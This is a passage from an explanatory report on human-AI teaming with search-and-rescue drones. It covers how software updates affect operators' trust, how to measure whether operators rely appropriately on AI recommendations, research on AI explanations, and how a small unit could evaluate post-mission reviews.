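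People who had seen one error bid an average of 27 cents, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, and the difference was not significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them. So participants did not react especially strongly to these errors, at least when they had just seen a summary of the tool's whole record.

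Participants may even have reacted too little to the number of errors. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, each use would be worth an average of 45, 35 or 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents, while bids fell by 6 cents. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had reason to expect a different success rate. As a precaution, the search team can show operators the counts along with the story of the deer.

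Counting doesn't help much with rare conditions. If the team searches in snow at dusk twice a year, it would need about 30 years to collect 59 missions, and the software would change many times before then. Simulation can produce hundreds of such missions overnight. Search suggests using simulators to give operators a "heatmap" of how reliable the AI is at different tasks.

But 299 simulated missions without a failure support an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate in the simulator, not over a real hillside. Simulated deer may be easier to recognise than real ones, and real cameras produce blur and noise that the simulator may leave out. *Search* warns that operators have to consider how sensor data differ between training and live missions. The team should therefore record simulated and live results in separate rows.

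The team can also test the simulator against its 20 real daylight missions, none of which had a wrong diversion. If the simulator predicted wrong diversions in 30 percent of daylight missions, the chance of this record would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so the simulator would almost certainly be wrong. A predicted rate of 5 percent would be consistent with this record, but so would many other rates. Where the simulator shows a weakness in the AI teammate, the team can plan a few real training flights to check it, for example at dusk over a field of livestock with volunteers walking nearby.

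### What an update does to this knowledge

Search points out that an AI with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still make an error because of a bug in its latest software update. After an update, the capability record describes the previous version of the system. Most of the record may still be accurate, but nobody knows which parts are.

An update can make the AI better and the team worse. Bansal and colleagues studied this in companion work on updates. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of it, treats a user's mental model as a judgement about which cases to trust the AI with. The researchers measure how far an update preserves the cases in which that trust was justified:

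compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old drone software judged 80 of 100 recorded heat sources correctly. The operator has learned exactly which kinds it gets wrong and always judges those 20 correctly without it, so the team gets all 100 right. The new version judges 88 correctly, but these include only 68 of the original 80. Its compatibility with the old version is 68/80, or 85 percent.

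If the operator keeps trusting the drones on the same 80 heat sources, 12 of those judgements will now be wrong. The operator will still check the other 20, although the new software gets all of them right. The drones' accuracy has risen from 80 to 88 percent, but the team's has fallen from 100 to 88 percent. With a fully compatible update, the team would still get all 100 right, and the operator could gradually check less.

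Real operators don't know an error boundary this well, so the loss would usually be smaller. But Bansal and colleagues report that more accurate updates hurt team performance in experiments with the assembly-line game when the updates were not backward compatible. They also found that standard retraining did not produce compatible updates in tests on three high-stakes prediction tasks. They proposed penalising new errors during training, though developers who do this may have to give up some accuracy for compatibility.

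The search team can't retrain the drones, but it can ask the supplier for a compatibility figure and a list of new errors. It can also run the new version on its own recorded heat sources before the next mission. The team should tell operators about the 12 new errors first, because experience has taught them to check those cases less carefully. The team then starts new rows for the new version and keeps the old ones as a guide to what to test. If the supplier updates software without notice, the team can tell which rows a flight belongs in only from the version number in that mission's log.

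Some aircraft can now switch autonomy software in flight. On 24 February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, completed a series of tests under Shield AI's Hivemind, then switched to Anduril's own Lattice and repeated the test points before landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

This was a demonstration, and the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first group of these aircraft. The demonstration was possible because the Air Force requires suppliers to separate "flight autonomy", which keeps the aircraft safe and controllable, from "mission autonomy", which decides how to carry out a pilot's instructions. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the official responsible for buying the aircraft, said the arrangement would allow quick changes and continual improvement.

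Separating the flight software from the mission software is meant to protect the aircraft's basic safety from a bad update. After a switch of mission software, the aircraft would look the same to a pilot but would in effect be a different teammate. What the pilot had learned about the old one might no longer apply. A capability record therefore has to be tied to the software version, with separate entries for what the flight and mission layers do. The display should also show which mission software is in control. Anduril's test is worth copying because repeating the same tasks on the same day rules out many other explanations for a difference between two versions.

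### Predictable teammates or useful surprises

Military aviators disagree about how predictable drone wingmen should be. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter instructor, wants to trust them as he trusts human wingmen, who have had the same training and behave in a "repeatable, consistent" way. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, he adds that pilots need thorough debriefs on why a drone acted as it did, and some real flights as well as simulated ones. People in the assembly-line game learned little about a teammate that failed inconsistently, which supports his case for consistency. *Brittle AI* likewise suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make for a better team than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

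Search thinks operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits. An AI on patrol might cut a corner of its route to cover more ground, for example, which may be a mistake or an improvement. Existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, and he argues that operators under stress will reject whatever they don't understand, including good ideas. "The reason you pay for an agent is improvisation," he writes, adding that a force unwilling to allow it should buy remote-controlled drones or missiles instead.

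Search's own test flying shows why the other side worries. On the first live flight of the autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the software only had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded it to a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. He had an expert on call and was watching for this kind of problem, but a pilot chasing an enemy fighter might be able to send the drone only one instruction every five minutes.

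Search takes this limit seriously, which narrows the disagreement. He wants the Air Force to treat a task as harder for the AI when the operator has little time to give commands, and to replace intuition with measured probabilities. He is in effect asking for predictable failure rates, even where nobody can predict the next manoeuvre. Neither officer presents data comparing the two approaches.

The team also has to notice a surprise before it can judge it on its merits, and the search operator took six minutes to notice. The team could reasonably let the drones choose their own paths inside a sector, where an odd-looking route does little harm and may be better than the planned one. At the sector boundary, it should require predictable behavior. Before leaving, a drone would have to alert the operator and wait, say, 20 seconds for a veto. The team can relax that rule for daylight flights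 once the record for the current software is long enough to justify it.

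## Checking whether the review improves the team

After several months of reviews, the search operator may find the meetings useful and feel that the drones' behaviour makes sense, but this is only weak evidence that the operator now makes better decisions with the drones. A team can measure five things, listed here from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
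|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask whether the review was worth the time | People can enjoy a meeting and learn nothing useful |
| Stated trust | Ask for a rating of the drones from 1 to 5 | More trust helps only an operator who trusted the drones too little |
| Prediction | Pause a replay and ask what the drone will do next | People may not use what they know when they have to decide |
| Appropriate reliance | Compare accepted and rejected recommendations with the right answers | Someone has to know the right answers |
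| Later missions | Record search times, missed people and unnoticed departures from a sector | Weather, terrain and luck also affect the results |

### Why satisfaction and trust can rise alone

An explanation can make an AI seem competent even when its recommendation is wrong. People also tend to rate an explanation before anyone has tested what they learned from it.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 65 people whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain level. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, recommended an answer. Participants saw two kinds of explanation: a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and photographs of four meals it considered similar. They trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44), and most preferred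 the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48 percent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 percent with the photographs. A team that chose an explanation type by surveying users would have picked the one that made errors harder to catch. The researchers suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and so accepted the recommendation.

Prediction tests can also miss such a difference. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. They were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation, and this time most preferred the photographs. The prediction task forced everyone to study the explanations, which people making real decisions can ignore. A search team should therefore follow each prediction question with one about what the operator would do.

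The same split appeared in a simulated search and rescue task. In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) had 46 people lead a team that included a robot. The robot either matched its explanation style to the leader's role or varied it at random. Leaders whose robot matched its style reported more trust, understanding and satisfaction, but Kap could not conclude that they were more aware of the situation or that their teams performed better.

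Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. They warn that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Someone may trust an AI because it usually agrees with them, or have to use one they distrust.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

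Suppose the drones make 100 recommendations about whether a heat source is a person or an animal, and 80 are right. The operator accepts or rejects each one. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to a right decision, and rejecting a right one leads to a wrong decision:

correct decisions = right recommendations accepted + wrong recommendations rejected

| | Before the reviews | After the reviews |
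|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 5 |
| All recommendations accepted | 84 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 70 + 15 = 85 |

After the reviews, the operator's correct decisions rise from 80 to 85, while acceptance falls from 84 to 75. A manager who tracked only acceptance might conclude that the reviews had damaged the operator's confidence in the drones. Before the reviews, the operator added nothing to the drones' accuracy, since accepting every recommendation would also have produced 80 correct decisions.

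The gain came from the operator getting better at picking out wrong recommendations to reject, not from general caution. If the operator had accepted 75 recommendations but had become no better at telling right from wrong, the numbers of right and wrong recommendations accepted would have fallen in proportion, to about 64 and 11. Adding the 9 or so wrong recommendations rejected gives 73 or 74 correct decisions, fewer than before.

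The total still doesn't show how much harm each error does. After the reviews, the operator accepts seven fewer wrong recommendations but rejects two more right ones. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong rejection does less than 7 / 2 = 3.5 times as much harm as a wrong acceptance. If the two extra rejections were of people the drones had correctly identified, and the seven avoided errors were wasted flights to deer, the team would be worse off. The team should therefore count "person" and "animal" recommendations separately.

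Five extra correct decisions in 100 could also be luck. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 fewer to 15 more. To have a good chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the team would need roughly 900 recommendations before the reviews and 900 after. The number of wrong recommendations the team accepted fell from 12 to 5 out of 20, a larger change that is easier to detect. About 35 wrong recommendations in each period would usually be enough, which means about 175 recommendations per period at the drones' error rate. Both estimates assume that the recommendations are independent.

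Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person had already reached the same answer as the AI, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. In a simulator, the team can solve this by asking operators for their own answer before showing them the drone's. It can then calculate two ratios, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives in a similar form:

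relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer / times the AI was right and the person was at first wrong

relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer / times the person was at first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose an operator gives an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the operator switches in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI was right and the operator was wrong, and keeps the original answer in 8 of the 10 cases where the operator was right and the AI was wrong, the ratios are 70 and 80 percent. A review that raised only the first ratio might be making the operator more compliant. Asking for an answer first can itself improve decisions, because it makes people think before they see the recommendation, so the team has to ask every time to keep the comparison fair.

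### Experiments on explanations and team results

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), by Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, is one of the experiments on explanations closest to working with drones. It used a Minecraft house-building task like the one in Gu and colleagues' testbed. Thirty players aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours' experience of the game, built the house alone and then three times with the same AI agent. During play with the agent, the display showed no explanation in one build, a short phrase about the agent's current decision in another, and the agent's decision tree with the active branch highlighted in the third. The researchers randomised the order of the three displays.

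The 13 slower builders, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. The 17 faster builders, whom they called experts, took longer with explanations. Yet overall, players rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation. The groups were small, and the researchers divided the players only after finding two clusters in their solo building times.

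In a companion study, 48 people watched the game instead of playing it, and explanations helped them understand the agent. The tree also helped them predict what it would do. So the experts probably built more slowly because they were reading during the game. A review after the mission avoids that slowdown, which is a good argument for holding one, but Paleja and colleagues did not test explanations given afterwards.

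Other researchers have studied people who receive one recommendation at a time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies reporting that explanations improved team results had used an AI far more accurate than its users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and the two together 75 percent. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their score, even if it doesn't help them understand anything.

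They therefore recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. On beer reviews, people alone judged the writer's opinion correctly 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, better than either alone. Highlighting words to explain the answer did not improve on this, with accuracy at 88 percent. On this task and on a set of law-school admission questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On book reviews it made them more accurate in those cases, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were easier to spot.

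Explanations in fluent prose have not solved this problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict students' results or strangers' incomes with help from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right roughly 70 percent of the time. People followed the model significantly more often when it added a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not change. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Similarly, a debrief assistant's well-written account of drone 2's turn could make the operator more willing to accept the next bad turn.

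Confidence can rise without accuracy too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing its explanation. They became more confident, but their accuracy stayed far below the 76 percent that the researchers had told them to expect from the AI. Everyone saw the explanation last, so it could help only by changing a decision they had already made.

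Some results are more favourable. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, explanations raised overall accuracy from 68 to 74 percent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports modest gains when people judged tutors' responses to students. In most conditions, people were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80 percent of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

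### Two meta-analyses

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered only generative AI and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Both report effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is similar to *d*.

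| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Studies with explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

On average, in both analyses, AI helped people, but the human-AI team did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The −0.35 estimate is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely, so neither average predicts how a particular team will perform.

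The 2024 analysis suggests that a human partner helps when people alone do better than the AI. In those cases, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). The researchers attribute this to people who are good at a task also being better at judging when to overrule the AI. In one experiment they describe, people alone identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. This supports giving operators practice at reading thermal images themselves as well as teaching them about the drones.

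The two results on explanations may not conflict. The 2026 finding concerns gains over people working alone, which can grow simply because explanations lead people to follow an AI that is better than they are. It also comes from comparing different experiments, so something else about the studies with explanations may account for it. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they already do in the drone team.

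### How far laboratory results apply to repeated missions

None of these experiments tested a post-task review, so their results may not apply to one. The participants mostly judged single recommendations from an unfamiliar AI, without colleagues or later discussion. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's literature review, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. An operator in a post-task review has time to study why the AI erred, can question others about it, and will work with the same AI again.

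Researchers often simplify the task on purpose. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains that participants made one delegation decision at a time and immediately saw the right answer so that researchers could separate changes in their beliefs about the AI from doubts about the task. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) used a procedure closer to a series of missions, in which people played six games with AI advisers and learned only later how their decisions had turned out. After each game, they described where they thought each adviser had been wrong. But everyone answered these questions, so the study cannot show whether answering them helped.

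The reply is reasonable, but the difference could make explanations either more or less helpful in operations. Participants in the study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues made up to 50 decisions and, at least when classifying product reviews, saw the right answer after each one. Explanations still did not help them, although they got more feedback than an operator gets on a real search. The controlled AAR/AI experiment is more encouraging, but its participants looked for an AI's faults rather than working with it.

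Long-term evidence is scarce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies and found that researchers had largely neglected how human-agent teams improve over time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so nobody can tell whether their effects persist. It cites a study of chess players in which some improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it.

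### An evaluation for a small unit

A unit has to test its reviews to know whether they work. Comparing missions before and after the reviews began is not enough, because operators improve with practice. If the team holds full reviews only after bad missions, the next mission will usually go better anyway, because a bad mission is often partly bad luck.

To compare full review meetings with ten-minute reviews, it is better to randomise the topics than to alternate the two formats or toss a coin between them after each mission. Alternating or tossing a coin is easy to organise, but whatever an operator learns in a full meeting will also help on the missions that follow a short one, which makes the formats look more alike than they are. To randomise the topics, the team lists 12 drone behaviours that operators need to understand, such as leaving a sector for a doubtful heat source or dismissing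 a person as an animal. It sorts them into six pairs of similar difficulty and tosses a coin to decide which topic in each pair gets the full review and which gets the short one. Operators encounter both sets of topics on their flights, so practice should improve their understanding of both.

Four operators could then follow this schedule:

1. *Before the reviews*, each operator takes a test of 24 short replays, two per topic. In one of the two the drone's recommendation is right, and in the other it is wrong.
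2. *During the next two months*, the team reviews the topics in the formats the coin chose.
3. *Just after the last review*, the operators take a second test with 24 new replays.
4. *Six weeks later*, they take a third, again with replays they have not seen.

In each replay, the operator predicts what the drone will recommend, gives their own answer, then sees the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. The replays must be new because someone who has discussed the deer at minute 41 can remember the answer without having learned anything that helps with the next deer. The three tests should be equally hard. One way to ensure this is to prepare three sets of replays and vary their order across operators. Whoever scores the answers should not know which topics had the full review.

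Suppose the four operators make the following numbers of correct final decisions.

| | Before | Just after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics with the full review | 24 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Topics with the short review | 24 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 28 of 48 |

extra effect of the full review = (34 − 24) − (28 − 24) = 6 decisions out of 48

The first row shows a lasting gain of 10, but a gain of 4 also appeared with the short review. Those 4 may come from practice, familiarity with the test or the short review itself. To separate these causes, the team would need a third set of topics that it does not review, and that set should not include anything that affects safety.

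With so few operators, the team should also count the pairs in which the topic with the full review came out ahead. If the format made no difference and there were no ties, that topic would come out ahead in all six pairs only once in 64 times. It would come out ahead in at least five about one time in nine, which is too often for that result to be convincing.

The six-week test matters because an AI's help can improve people's decisions without teaching them anything. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people judged news better during conversations with an AI but did not learn to detect false stories themselves. Operators should therefore take the tests without the debrief assistant. Operators may also pick up the AI's errors. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes medical trainees who received advice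 from a biased AI and then repeated its bias when they later made decisions without it. A few replays should check for this, for example by asking operators to classify the kind of image that drone 1 misclassified as an animal.

The drones' software has to stay the same throughout. If an update changes how the drones handle a topic, the team should drop that topic's pair or start it again. Meanwhile, the team can record how long each departure from a sector goes unnoticed on live missions. A drop in that time would support the test results, but a few real searches over different ground can't prove much by themselves.

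### What the review costs

A one-hour meeting of five people takes five person-hours. If merging the logs, choosing which decisions to review and testing the explanations adds another six, each full review takes 11 person-hours, compared with less than one for a ten-minute review by the same people.

Suppose four full reviews take 44 person-hours in total and produce the improvement in the earlier example, five more correct decisions per 100 recommendations. With 50 recommendations per mission, the team would make 2.5 more correct decisions per mission, or 50 more over 20 missions, at just under one person-hour of review each. If the benefit lasted only five missions, because people forgot or an update changed the drones, the team would make only 12 or 13 more, at about three and a half person-hours each. Whether that is worth the time depends on the decisions, since one of them could be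 about the image that shows the missing hiker.

The full review might do better only because operators spent longer on those topics. To test this, the team can use simulator practice to give the short-review topics the same extra time. If practice works as well as the full review, it is the better choice because it needs no meeting and little preparation. A shorter meeting may also be enough. A sensible format to test against the full hour is a 20-minute review of the most important decision, which is about as long as the average debrief in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis.
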